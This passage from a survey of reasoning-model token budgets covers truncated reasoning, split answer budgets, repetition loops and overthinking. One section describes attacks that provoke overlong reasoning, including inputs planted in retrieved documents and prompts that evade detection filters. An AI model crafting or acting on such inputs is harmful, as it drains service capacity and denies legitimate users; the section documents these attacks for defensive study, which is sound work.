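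The paper's other general claim is that larger models lose more under a small cap, but its figures fit model generation better than size. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 36.2 points, Qwen3.5-9B's by 77.7 and Qwen3.5-27B's by 77.1. The 27B model lost so much because it finished only 0.7% of its responses. The 9B model is barely larger than the 8B, which belongs to an older generation, yet it lost about twice as much. Tripling the size from 9B to 27B made almost no difference. In a supplementary run on 120 questions, Qwen3-32B, also from the older generation, lost 38.3 points, close to the 8B's loss. The pattern suggests that a deployer may need a new cap after upgrading to a newer model of the same size.

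With reasoning on, the 27B model still scored lower on GSM8K at 4,096 tokens, at 87.5% against 98.0% for direct answers. About three quarters of its responses finished, and 98.0% of those were right, the same as with reasoning off. According to the formula, reasoning could at best tie with direct answers, and only if practically every response finished. The problems are too easy for this model to gain from reasoning at any cap.

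Small differences in these results are weak evidence, because Nie and colleagues put the variation between runs at 5 to 10 points. They ran one configuration with the same settings on two types of graphics card and got 67.5% on one and 73.0% on the other. The gaps at low caps are much larger than this variation, but reasoning's lead on MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens is only 2.4 points, so the location of that crossover remains uncertain.

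### A separate allowance for the answer

If reasoning uses up the tokens that the answer needs, one remedy is to give the answer its own. Nie and colleagues call this split-budget generation. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, their system worked in three steps:

1. The model answers directly, with up to 512 tokens. If it finishes, the system keeps the answer. This settled 216 of the 500 problems.
2. Otherwise the model starts again with reasoning on, under a larger cap. If it finishes, the system keeps that answer.
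3. If the cap cuts it off, the system gives the question and the unfinished reasoning to the same model with reasoning off, and allows 256 new tokens for an answer.

The comparison system skipped the third step and took whatever answer it could find in the cut-off text. With a reasoning cap of 2,048 tokens, the split system scored 67.2% and the comparison system 55.0%. With a cap of 4,096, the scores were 74.0% and 71.8%. The gap narrowed because the third step can help only when the cap cuts off the reasoning, which happened on 259 problems at the lower cap and 157 at the higher.

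Direct answers with a cap of 2,048 tokens scored 68.4%, slightly more than the three-step system at the lower cap. A stronger version of the system, with a 4,096-token reasoning cap, 512 tokens for the answer and a retry when the software could not clearly read an answer, reached 78.8%. Taking a majority vote over five direct answers reached 76.6% with about the same number of generated tokens, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two methods made different mistakes, so a combination did best, at 83.6%. These token counts exclude the unfinished reasoning that was read back in, which averaged 1,286 tokens per problem for the stronger system.

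Nie and colleagues argue that the third step works mainly because it turns reasoning off. A model still reasoning would mostly spend extra tokens on more reasoning, whereas with reasoning off it has to answer. On 64 problems that the model failed to finish in 4,096 tokens, the second pass got 68.8% right, compared with 37.5% for the answers in the cut-off text. But the prompt also changed, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of turning reasoning off.

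*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) has a similar difficulty. Ending the reasoning at 512 tokens and allowing 1,500 more for the answer reduced truncation and produced more readable answers in nine of twelve combinations of model and task, but it also raised the total allowance from 512 tokens to 2,012.

The 27B model seemed to gain much more from a separate answer pass than the roughly 22 points that the 8B model's results had implied. Over three runs of 200 MATH-500 problems, it averaged 79.5% with the pass and 45.0% without it, although Nie and colleagues reconstructed the 45.0% figure from server logs.

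Very short reasoning can be worse than none. On GSM8K, Nie and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason for 256 tokens, then gave it another 256 to answer directly from that unfinished reasoning. It scored 67.6%, compared with 87.0% when it answered directly without prior reasoning under a 256-token cap. The unfinished reasoning may have led the model away from solutions it would otherwise have found.

A related test reserved the second half of a 512-token cap for the answer and got 56.0%, exactly the same score as without the reserve. The paper takes this as proof that short reasoning is poor even when the answer has room. But the two runs also had the same average length and the same share of responses at the cap, so the reserve may never have taken effect.

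*R³-Bench* (2026), which tests how models divide a limited budget among several problems, uses the same arrangement for a different purpose. It counts the reasoning against the budget but not the second pass that writes out the answers, so a model doesn't lose points because its answers take many tokens to write.

### How much unfinished reasoning is worth

The second pass is an example of a forced answer, which a model must give from reasoning that was cut short. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, measured the value of such answers on seven reasoning models and five multiple-choice benchmarks. Most of the models were much larger than those in *The Coupling Tax*. They saved each model's complete reasoning, cut the text at a chosen point, and asked the same model to choose an answer based on what remained. If the model had finished before the cut, they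 kept its original answer.

Forced answers averaged 53.4% accuracy with no reasoning. Accuracy rose to 65.5% with 500 tokens of reasoning, 71.7% with 1,500 and 75.0% with 4,000, compared with 76.9% for the full runs. The first 500 tokens provided about half of the total gain. Stopping at 1,500 tokens cost 38% as much as running to the end, by the paper's estimate. The averages include answers from runs that finished before the limit, which makes the forced answers look better than they were. On the roughly 6,500 runs that the 1,500-token limit cut short, the forced answers were right 56.4% of the time.

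| Model | Full reasoning | Limit of 1,500 tokens | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 76.5% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 77.6% | 74.3% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.2% | 74.3% | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 79.1% | 74.3% | 4.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 78.8% | 73.3% | 5.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.8% | 69.3% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.0% | 59.9% | 10.1 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro lost little partly because it reasons briefly. It finished within the limit on 59% to 94% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Qwen3.8 Flash finished far fewer, as few as 15% on one medical benchmark, but lost only slightly more. Either its early reasoning was informative or it could answer many of the questions without reasoning. The large loss for gpt-oss-120b may be partly due to the method. Wang and colleagues forced answers from it and GLM-5.3 Flash with a different prompt, which left almost no room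 for text.

The limit's effect depended more on the kind of question than on the model. Accuracy fell by one point on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but from 88.3% to 72.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On SuperGPQA, another test of graduate knowledge, it fell by under 2 points on easy questions and nearly 16 on hard ones. Multiple-choice tests also make forced answers look better than they are, because a model can guess correctly without working out the answer.

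A limit of 1,500 tokens may cover all of one model's reasoning and a tenth of another's. Wang and colleagues measured how useful a given share of the reasoning is by passing it to other models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in a mode that only selects an option, scored 56.0% from the question alone. It gained 3.5 points when given reasoning cut off after the first 10%, 12.4 when the cut was halfway through, and 19.8 when it was at the end, though it saw only the last thousand or so tokens before each cut. These figures measure how useful the text was to a different model, and the model that wrote it might have done better or worse.

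The choice of reader also affected the scores. Jev, a model that scores a fixed set of options without writing any text, averaged 75.8% at the 1,500-token limit, 4.1 points above the original models' own forced answers. Part of that lead came from Jev's own knowledge, since it scored 68.0% with no reasoning to read.

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, tested shortened reasoning on programming tasks, where guessing does not help. They kept the first quarter, half or three quarters of the reasoning from four open-weight models and had Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning turned off, write the code from it. The table shows the share of correct programs on HumanEval Pro, a set of 164 tasks.

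| Source of the reasoning | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 72.0% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 72.4% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 79.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76.4% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.0% | 75.8% | 78.0% | 77.4% |

Huang and colleagues found no statistically significant loss from dropping the second half of the reasoning, for any model or benchmark. This result is weaker than it sounds, because even complete reasoning added only 6 to 8 points to the 71.1% that Qwen3-32B averaged in separate runs with no reasoning to work from, and 164 tasks are too few to detect the loss of a fraction of that gain. The first quarter of Qwen3-32B's own reasoning added about one point.

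Longer reasoning appears to improve accuracy in mathematics. *ThinkBit* (2026) forced Qwen3-1.7B to answer MATH-500 problems after a set number of reasoning tokens. Accuracy was 74.2% after 1,000 tokens, 82.4% after 4,000 and 90.0% after 16,000, almost the same as without a forced stop. A heavily compressed version of the model did worse with more reasoning, scoring 43.2% when stopped at 4,000 tokens and 27.8% when allowed up to 32,000, probably because so many of its responses never finished. In a similar experiment, *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) removed 67.4% of the reasoning tokens and reported an 8.6% decline in accuracy.

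### What carries over to commercial models

The formula holds for any model that works under a cap, and a deployer can estimate most of its terms without seeing the reasoning. Status codes, where they are reliable, give *F*. Grading a sample of finished answers gives *p*. If exhausted calls return no text, *q* is zero. The term *d* is harder to estimate because several of the strongest commercial models have no setting that turns reasoning off. For those models, the deployer has to compare against a lower effort setting or a different model.

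The specific caps don't apply to other models and tasks. The crossover near 2,000 tokens is for small models on school arithmetic, while OpenAI advises reserving 25,000, more than ten times as many. But higher caps don't remove the problem on hard questions. In *Recursive Agentic Reasoning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three large models 16,000 tokens each. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned nothing for 51.2% of the questions, while Qwen3.6-plus always answered.

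OpenAI's GPT-5 showed the same effect on binary addition. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), between 3% and 25% of the model's responses at "medium" effort ran out of tokens, depending on how the prompt presented the numbers. Counting these as wrong lowered measured accuracy by up to 0.58 on a normalised scale at some problem sizes. The failures were most common at intermediate sizes, so the share of responses that finish need not fall steadily as problems get harder.

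A natural stop is harder to interpret when the provider hides the reasoning. The provider's system could cut the reasoning short and force an answer, as Google's may have done in two of the Gemini calls. The response would then look finished but might be no more accurate than the forced answers that Wang and colleagues measured.

Split-budget generation needs the text of the unfinished reasoning. When a model runs out of tokens while reasoning, Zhang and colleagues' software prompts it to answer from that text. Their models returned the text, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return a summary at most, and none of these studies tested whether a summary is enough.

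A deployer without the text can still send the question again. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per question and took the most common answer, ignoring empty ones. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, by 6 points on average, and generally rose most where single calls had most often come back empty. But all five of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's responses were empty on 32.2% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions. If each attempt had independently had a 51.2% chance of running out of tokens, all five would have failed on only about 3.5% of the questions. Whether the model ran out therefore depended mostly on the question, and another attempt at those questions under the same cap would probably have failed too.

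## Studies of reasoning that does not stop

A larger output cap does not help when the reasoning would never end, as apparently happened with the small Qwen models that Kojic and colleagues tested. In many such cases the model keeps repeating the same passage, a failure researchers call a loop or "doom loop".

### How often reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured loops in nine open-weight reasoning models on 60 AIME problems. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, capping each response at about 30,000 tokens. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values increase the chance that it picks a different one.

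Pipis and colleagues deliberately used a strict test, counting a response as a loop if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. A looser test (10 tokens, 10 times) flagged 49% of responses from Alibaba's QwQ-32B at temperature zero, while the strict test flagged 4%. When they read responses that only the looser test had flagged, they found that nearly all were harmless, such as solutions that kept using the same algebraic expression. However, the strict test misses a model that repeats the same reasoning in different words.

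At temperature zero, every model looped in some of its responses. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained to imitate QwQ-32B's reasoning, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B itself. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from R1, the rate was 76% for the 1.5B version, 49% for the 7B and 37% for the 32B.

Hard problems generally produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13% of attempts at the 20 easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, however, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating sentences that announced it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

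A student model that learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute loops to errors in learning, and propose two ways such errors could start a loop.

### How a loop starts

In the first mechanism, the model tends to take an easy step that makes no progress instead of a hard one that would. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and otherwise goes back over something it has already established. Going back is easy to imitate, but the right step depends on the problem. Suppose also that there are five equally common kinds of problem, each with its own right step, and that the student can't tell them apart.

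This student has to use the same probabilities for every problem, and training pushes them towards the overall frequencies in the teacher's examples. Going back makes up 30% of those examples, and each of the five right steps makes up a fifth of the remaining 70%, or 14%. In general, if the teacher goes back with probability *p* and there are *n* hard steps that the student can't distinguish, Proposition 3.1 of the paper gives the student's best probabilities:

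easy step: *p*; each hard step: (1 − *p*) / *n*

The teacher's most likely step is the right one, with probability 0.70, but the student is more likely to go back (0.30) than to take the right step (0.14). At temperature zero, the student therefore goes back each time it reaches the same decision. When the probability of going back, *p*, is 0.3, this happens whenever there are three or more hard steps that the student can confuse.

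Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model to navigate a graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. At temperature zero, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing a branch at random. With shorter branches, which made the right choice easier to learn, the loops disappeared. Pipis and colleagues later found an error in how they had trained these small models and retrained them, but their main conclusions held.

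The same pattern appears in a real response. OpenThinker3-1.5B, working on a problem about pairs of letters, kept restating that each pair goes in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues took the text up to the final loop and had both models continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 classified 34 of the teacher's continuations as containing a useful insight, compared with one of the student's.

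The second mechanism can occur without a hard step. The teacher tries the five branches at random, each 20% of the time, and returns to the start after a wrong one. The student learns almost the right probabilities but tends to favour the same branch each time it returns. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. At temperature zero, it therefore retried branches that had already failed and reached the goal only 44% of the time. In a comparable AIME response, the model reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake that had caused it.

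### Why more randomness is only a partial cure

Raising the temperature makes a loop less likely because the model more often takes a step other than the most probable one. With the probabilities from the first example, the student would go back about 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and about 30% at a temperature of 1. Its chance of going back 20 times in a row would fall from about 12% to almost zero.

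The right step would still have only a 14% probability at a temperature of 1, compared with 70% for the teacher. If each failure led to one retry, the student would need about seven attempts on average and the teacher 1.4. This explains how responses can stop looping but remain too long. In a version of the graph task whose training examples included some wrong turns, the student's responses at this temperature were 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's. Where the learning errors were small, as in the second mechanism, the lengths were almost equal. The OpenThinker3 models fit the first pattern because at higher temperatures they mostly stopped looping but still wrote more than their teacher.

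A loop also becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts, because each repetition raises the probability that the next token will continue it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show that top-p sampling, a common method of choosing tokens, can then make the loop impossible to leave. It keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%, and discards the rest. At that threshold, if the token that continues the loop has a probability of 90% or more, it is the only one left. Without the cut-off, a loop that continued with a probability of 99.9% per token would still end after about 1,000 tokens on average.

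Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times in the input of eleven small models. With a 90% sampling cut-off, the models could not break out of the repetition during the last ten repeats for between 71% and 100% of the passages. Without the cut-off, they could break out for every passage. Default settings that make ordinary text more coherent can thus make a probable repetition certain.

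Operators can also penalise tokens or passages that the model has already used. DRY is one such penalty, popular with people who run models locally. Chen and Wang designed another that grows each time a passage recurs. Adding it to DRY cut the number of loops that reached the length limit from 150 to none in 1,800 responses to prompts for structured text. DRY itself lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2.5 to 14.2 points, probably because correct working also repeats itself. Replacing DRY's main term with the new penalty avoided that loss and left one response at the length limit.

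### LoopBench and the dispute over model size

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems from tasks that tend to cause loops. Three of its seven tasks are long calculations, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits, and four are puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which the model repeats whole sentences. The table gives looping rates with reasoning on. The open-weight models ran at a temperature of 0.6, and the last three models ran at their providers' default settings.

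| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13.7% | 8.7% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
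| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

These rates come from problems chosen to cause loops. On AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 never looped. Statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models, while numerical loops were also common in models that answer directly.

Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. One of the paper's sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the right answer ends in 700 zeros, and a correct response would exceed the 500-token threshold if the model writes one digit per token. The paper doesn't report how many problems have this flaw.

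Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between loops and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models in a family loop more. The table partly reconciles these findings. Statement loops became less common with size in both Qwen families, but numerical loops became more common in Qwen3, so the totals barely changed. Duan and colleagues also point to a distilled 8B model with a total of only 15.4%. However, it comes from a later DeepSeek release than the distilled models in the table, so its low rate may reflect better training.

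Another difference is that Duan and colleagues applied a mild repetition penalty to the open-weight models, while Pipis and colleagues used none. This may be one reason R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped on 10% of AIME problems in Duan's study and 37% in Pipis's, each at the lowest temperature tested. Duan's AIME set had only 30 problems, so a single loop changed the rate by 3.3 percentage points, which is too coarse to show a trend with model size.

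*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) supports the link between model size and looping. It examined failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems by two distilled models and counted how many resumed from a point that the model had already rejected. At temperature zero, 83% of the 1.5B model's failed attempts did so, compared with 52% of the 7B model's. Most of the evidence suggests that larger models in a family repeat sentences and ideas less, but repeated digits seem to follow a different pattern.

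### Warning signs before the repetition

Models repeat ideas before they repeat words. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences in a response by the model's internal state as it wrote them. Before a statement loop began, the model was already cycling through the same few groups in different words, and many of its sentences began with "Wait", "But" or "Maybe".

Researchers built a detector that raises an alarm when a model's internal states drift towards those typical of loops. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the repetition began, with an average lead of at least 1,300 tokens. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

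About half the responses in these tests were loops, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. On R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it caught 76% of loops and had a false alarm rate of 28%. If 50 of every 1,000 responses looped, it would catch 38 of them and raise 266 false alarms, so only one alarm in eight would be right. Stopping the model at every alarm would interrupt many responses that were not looping.

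*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the model's attention to try to separate useful reflection from excessive reflection and verbatim loops. Attention is the weight the model gives to each earlier token when it writes the next one. When the system detects excessive reflection or a loop, it adjusts these weights. This lowered the loop rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. As in Duan's work, attention became abnormal before any text repeated.

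A deployer who uses a closed model can't apply any of these methods. The 30-token test needs the full reasoning text, and the early warnings need the model's internal states or attention. Providers have this data and could run the checks, but their customers have only coarser signals such as token counts.

### Loops in newer models

Loops still occur in models released in 2026. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 4, Google's family of open-weight models, on requests for long factual lists. The smallest model, with reasoning off, looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. When asked to list the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, the 31B model looped in five of eight attempts with reasoning on and in none with it off.

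Lazaridis and colleagues changed a small number of each model's internal components, and loops on new prompts and random seeds fell from 46 in 384 responses to 12. When they allowed longer responses, many of the remaining failures in the two larger models consisted of the model repeatedly correcting itself about a fact it apparently could not recall, rather than repeating one phrase. A test for repeated text can easily miss this, and a larger token cap would not supply the missing fact.

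They also found that a strong repetition penalty can itself cause a model to use up its token budget. When they applied one to a smaller Gemma 4 model, 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task ran to the maximum length, with increasingly garbled code. The penalty had discouraged the model from reusing commands that the program needed several times.

In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), models that used more reasoning tokens also repeated themselves more. Qwen3.5-4B repeated itself most on the tasks where it scored worst. This is only a correlation, and hard tasks could cause both the repetition and the low scores. Some developers now train models not to loop. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes a training stage that finds the token where a loop began and trains the model to prefer other tokens it had given a reasonable probability there.

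None of these studies measured loops in the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. Outside researchers could see some loops in the models' answers, but they can't check the hidden reasoning for loops.

### Inputs that provoke long reasoning

An attacker can cause long reasoning on purpose. In this form of denial-of-service attack, a few ordinary-looking requests take up an unusual amount of computing time, whereas a conventional attack floods the service with requests. Questions with missing premises can have a similar effect without any attacker.

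The attacker only needs to be able to send text. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed the inputs in *Inducing Overthink* with about 60 queries per model. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-R1's longest response to a set of mathematics problems became 26.1 times as long, growing from 467 to 12,206 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average response to simple word problems became only 1.3 times as long. Inputs developed on a small open-weight model also worked on four larger ones, making their average responses to word problems 2.3 to 8.1 times as long. An attacker can therefore do most of the preparation without contacting the target.

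Some attackers don't need to send the request themselves. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that places text in documents that a product later retrieves for its model to read. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) also covers hidden triggers in the model and inputs that interfere with normal stopping.

Mou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking*, counted reasoning tokens and visible answer tokens separately for several commercial models. The table gives the average counts without and with their attack.

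| Model | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 3,643 → 5,422 | 374 → 16,848 | 5.5 times |
| GPT-5 nano | 2,996 → 7,093 | 344 → 1,385 | 2.5 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,253 → 8,788 | 683 → 5,997 | 7.6 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,139 → 11,979 | 306 → 10,531 | 5.1 times |

About nine tenths of the extra tokens from Qwen 3.5 Plus were in the visible answer, so a limit on reasoning alone would have done little to contain the cost.

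These attacks are hard to detect because the responses resemble legitimate work on a difficult problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, tested ten models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Their most effective attack produced an average of 18,759 tokens per response, compared with 11,926 for ordinary AIME problems. They then tested two filters against a version of this attack on Qwen3-32B. One filter checked the prompt, and the other checked the first 2,000 tokens of the output. Together the filters flagged 1.6% of the attacks, but they caught every instance of two older methods.

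Liu and colleagues also simulated a server on which 10% of requests were hostile. With a cap of about 4,000 tokens, those requests took up 27.4% of the computing time and the server handled 28.5% fewer legitimate requests per minute. With a cap of about 32,000, they took up 64.3% of the computing time and the server handled 49.8% fewer legitimate requests. The legitimate requests were short factual questions. Hostile requests would probably take up a smaller share of the computing time on a service whose customers ask harder questions, but those customers would also lose most from a low cap.

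## Experiments on overthinking: when more reasoning lowers accuracy

Most responses neither loop nor run out of tokens, but their reasoning can still continue past the point where it helps. This overthinking may only waste tokens, or it may turn a right answer into a wrong one, and these effects need separate evidence. If a model finds the right answer after 500 tokens, checks it for another 5,000 and then gives it, the response is evidence that overthinking wastes tokens, but not that it lowers accuracy.

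Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish two kinds of overthinking, verbose and harmful. In both, the model could have answered correctly at some earlier point, but its final answer is wrong only in harmful overthinking.

The early evidence was mostly about wasted tokens. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, found that reasoning models used far more tokens than conventional models on simple arithmetic for little gain in accuracy. Fan and colleagues (2025) reported more overthinking on questions that lack a necessary premise. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which have to choose between reasoning further and acting. Overthinking lowered the agents' performance and raised costs in that study, according to Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Later studies examined single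 responses to find where the useful reasoning ended.

### Stopping the reasoning at successive points

The main method, prefix probing, collects forced answers like those in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* at successive points in a single response. Plotting their accuracy against the length of the partial text, or prefix, gives a curve for that response.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy at successive points in the reasoning of six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 963 questions from AIME, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and each model reasoned through each question 16 times. They cut each response roughly every 256 tokens, generated 16 answers at each cut, and took the share of correct answers as the accuracy at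 that point.

They define the peak as the earliest point with the highest accuracy, and calculate two measures from it:

overthinking ratio = 1 − (reasoning tokens up to the peak) / (all reasoning tokens)

accuracy degradation = accuracy at the peak − accuracy at the end

If a response uses 8,000 reasoning tokens, first reaches its highest accuracy of 90% at 3,000 tokens and ends at 80%, then 62.5% of its tokens come after that peak and its accuracy falls by 10 points.

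| Model | Share of reasoning after the peak | Accuracy lost by the end, in points |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.1% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.5% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 74.4% | 5.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 13.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.8% | 9.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68.6% | 8.9 |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 |

A larger share of reasoning after the accuracy peak did not mean a larger loss of accuracy. The model with the largest share lost the least. On MATH-500, 78.8% of the reasoning came after the peak and accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, compared with 61.4% and 17.0 points on GPQA-Diamond. Most steps late in a response left accuracy unchanged. Among those that changed it, decreases became more common relative to increases, and in some late stretches they outnumbered them.

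The losses are measured against accuracy at the best stopping point, not accuracy without reasoning. The six models averaged 36.3% without reasoning and 72.3% after they finished reasoning, so reasoning roughly doubled their accuracy.

Caldarella and colleagues applied a similar method to five models that reason about images and to two that they tested on text alone. They cut the reasoning at line breaks and made the model answer by adding a sentence saying it had suddenly found the answer. They then looked for the first cut after which the model answered correctly.

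On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, all five image models scored within about a point of their usual accuracy when they answered without reasoning, which is evidence that the reasoning was wasted. However, on MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised one model's score from 26.2% to 52.8%.

To measure the harm from further reasoning, they compared the share of questions a model got right at the end with the share it got right at one or more cutoff points in its reasoning. Qwen3 finished with the right answer on 55.8% of GPQA questions but gave it at some point on 77.9%. On AIME 2025, the figures were 58.3% and 91.7%. InternS1, the other text model, had gaps of 20 percentage points on GPQA and 33 on AIME.

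Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify, by cause, 4,842 cases in which an image model went from a correct answer to a wrong one. Most cases involved faulty logic or a misreading of the image, and arithmetic slips were never the most common cause. In one example, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then claimed that there were two on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five.

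### How much a stopping rule could gain

Both studies find the best stopping point by grading the answers first, which a working system cannot do. This raises two problems.

Random noise can inflate Guan and colleagues' measure of accuracy loss, which can never be negative because the end of the reasoning is itself one of the candidates for the peak. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 30 cuts, so that extra reasoning neither helps nor hurts. With 16 answers per cut, the highest score will average about 75% by luck. The measured loss would then be about 25 points, although the true loss is zero. The bias is smaller when nearly all or nearly none of the answers at each cut are right, because scores then vary less by chance.

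Guan and colleagues' own data show the bias. When they recalculated the loss from only four answers per cut, it averaged 11.1 points, compared with 9.9 for eight answers, 9.3 for twelve and 9.0 for all sixteen. These figures lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against one over the square root of the number of answers. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points. This rough extrapolation suggests that about a fifth of the reported loss is noise. The share of reasoning after the peak also fell, from 74.7% with four answers to 64.3% with sixteen, so the true share may be lower still.

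Caldarella and colleagues' measure is more affected by luck, because it counts a question as solved if the answer is correct at any cut. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of ten cuts would be right at least once 94% of the time. It would be right at an earlier cut but wrong at the last one 69% of the time, and the method would count this as harmful overthinking. Luck has a smaller effect on real responses, because their successive answers are not independent guesses.

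Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but they found more harmful overthinking on free-form questions (24% versus 11%). The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different questions. The AIME results are better evidence that models abandon correct answers, although the 2025 set has only 30 problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

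The other problem is deciding when to stop reasoning. Guan and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy that each of three kinds of stopping rule could reach with perfect hindsight. Reasoning to the end reached 72.3% accuracy.

| What the rule chooses | Highest accuracy | Share of tokens needed to match full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| For each question, full reasoning or none | about 73% | 71.4% |
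| For each question, a cap on reasoning tokens | about 76% | 35.0% |
| For each response, its own stopping point | about 81% | 14.2% |

The 81% figure comes from stopping every response at its measured peak, so it is another way of expressing the nine-point loss. A rule that sets one cap for all responses to the same question could gain only about 4 points, even with the answer key. The possible savings in tokens are much larger. Guan and colleagues also tested one published method of each of the three kinds, and none reached these upper limits.

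Caldarella and colleagues tested a stopping rule that needs no answer key. They stopped the image models once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps in a row, which shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy. With five steps, the average length fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. With two steps, length fell to 5.1 and accuracy to 63.2%. The rule often stopped on a wrong answer that the model would later have corrected. Stopping at the first correct answer, which requires an answer key, would have raised accuracy by about 10 points.

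They also report that the five-step rule raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. This increase is hard to interpret. Under their definition, accuracy plus the harmful rate is the share of questions the model got right at any point. Shorter reasoning can't increase that share, yet it rises from 76.6% to 82.7%.

### Inverse scaling with reasoning length

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so they built or adapted tasks to provoke one. They tested nine models from 2025 or earlier, including three Claude models and three from OpenAI's o-series.

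The experiments varied reasoning length in two ways. In the assigned-length test, the prompt gave the model a token budget and told it in capital letters to use all its thinking tokens. For OpenAI's models, the test used the effort setting instead. The natural-length test mentioned no budget. It collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning, and compared accuracy at each rank.

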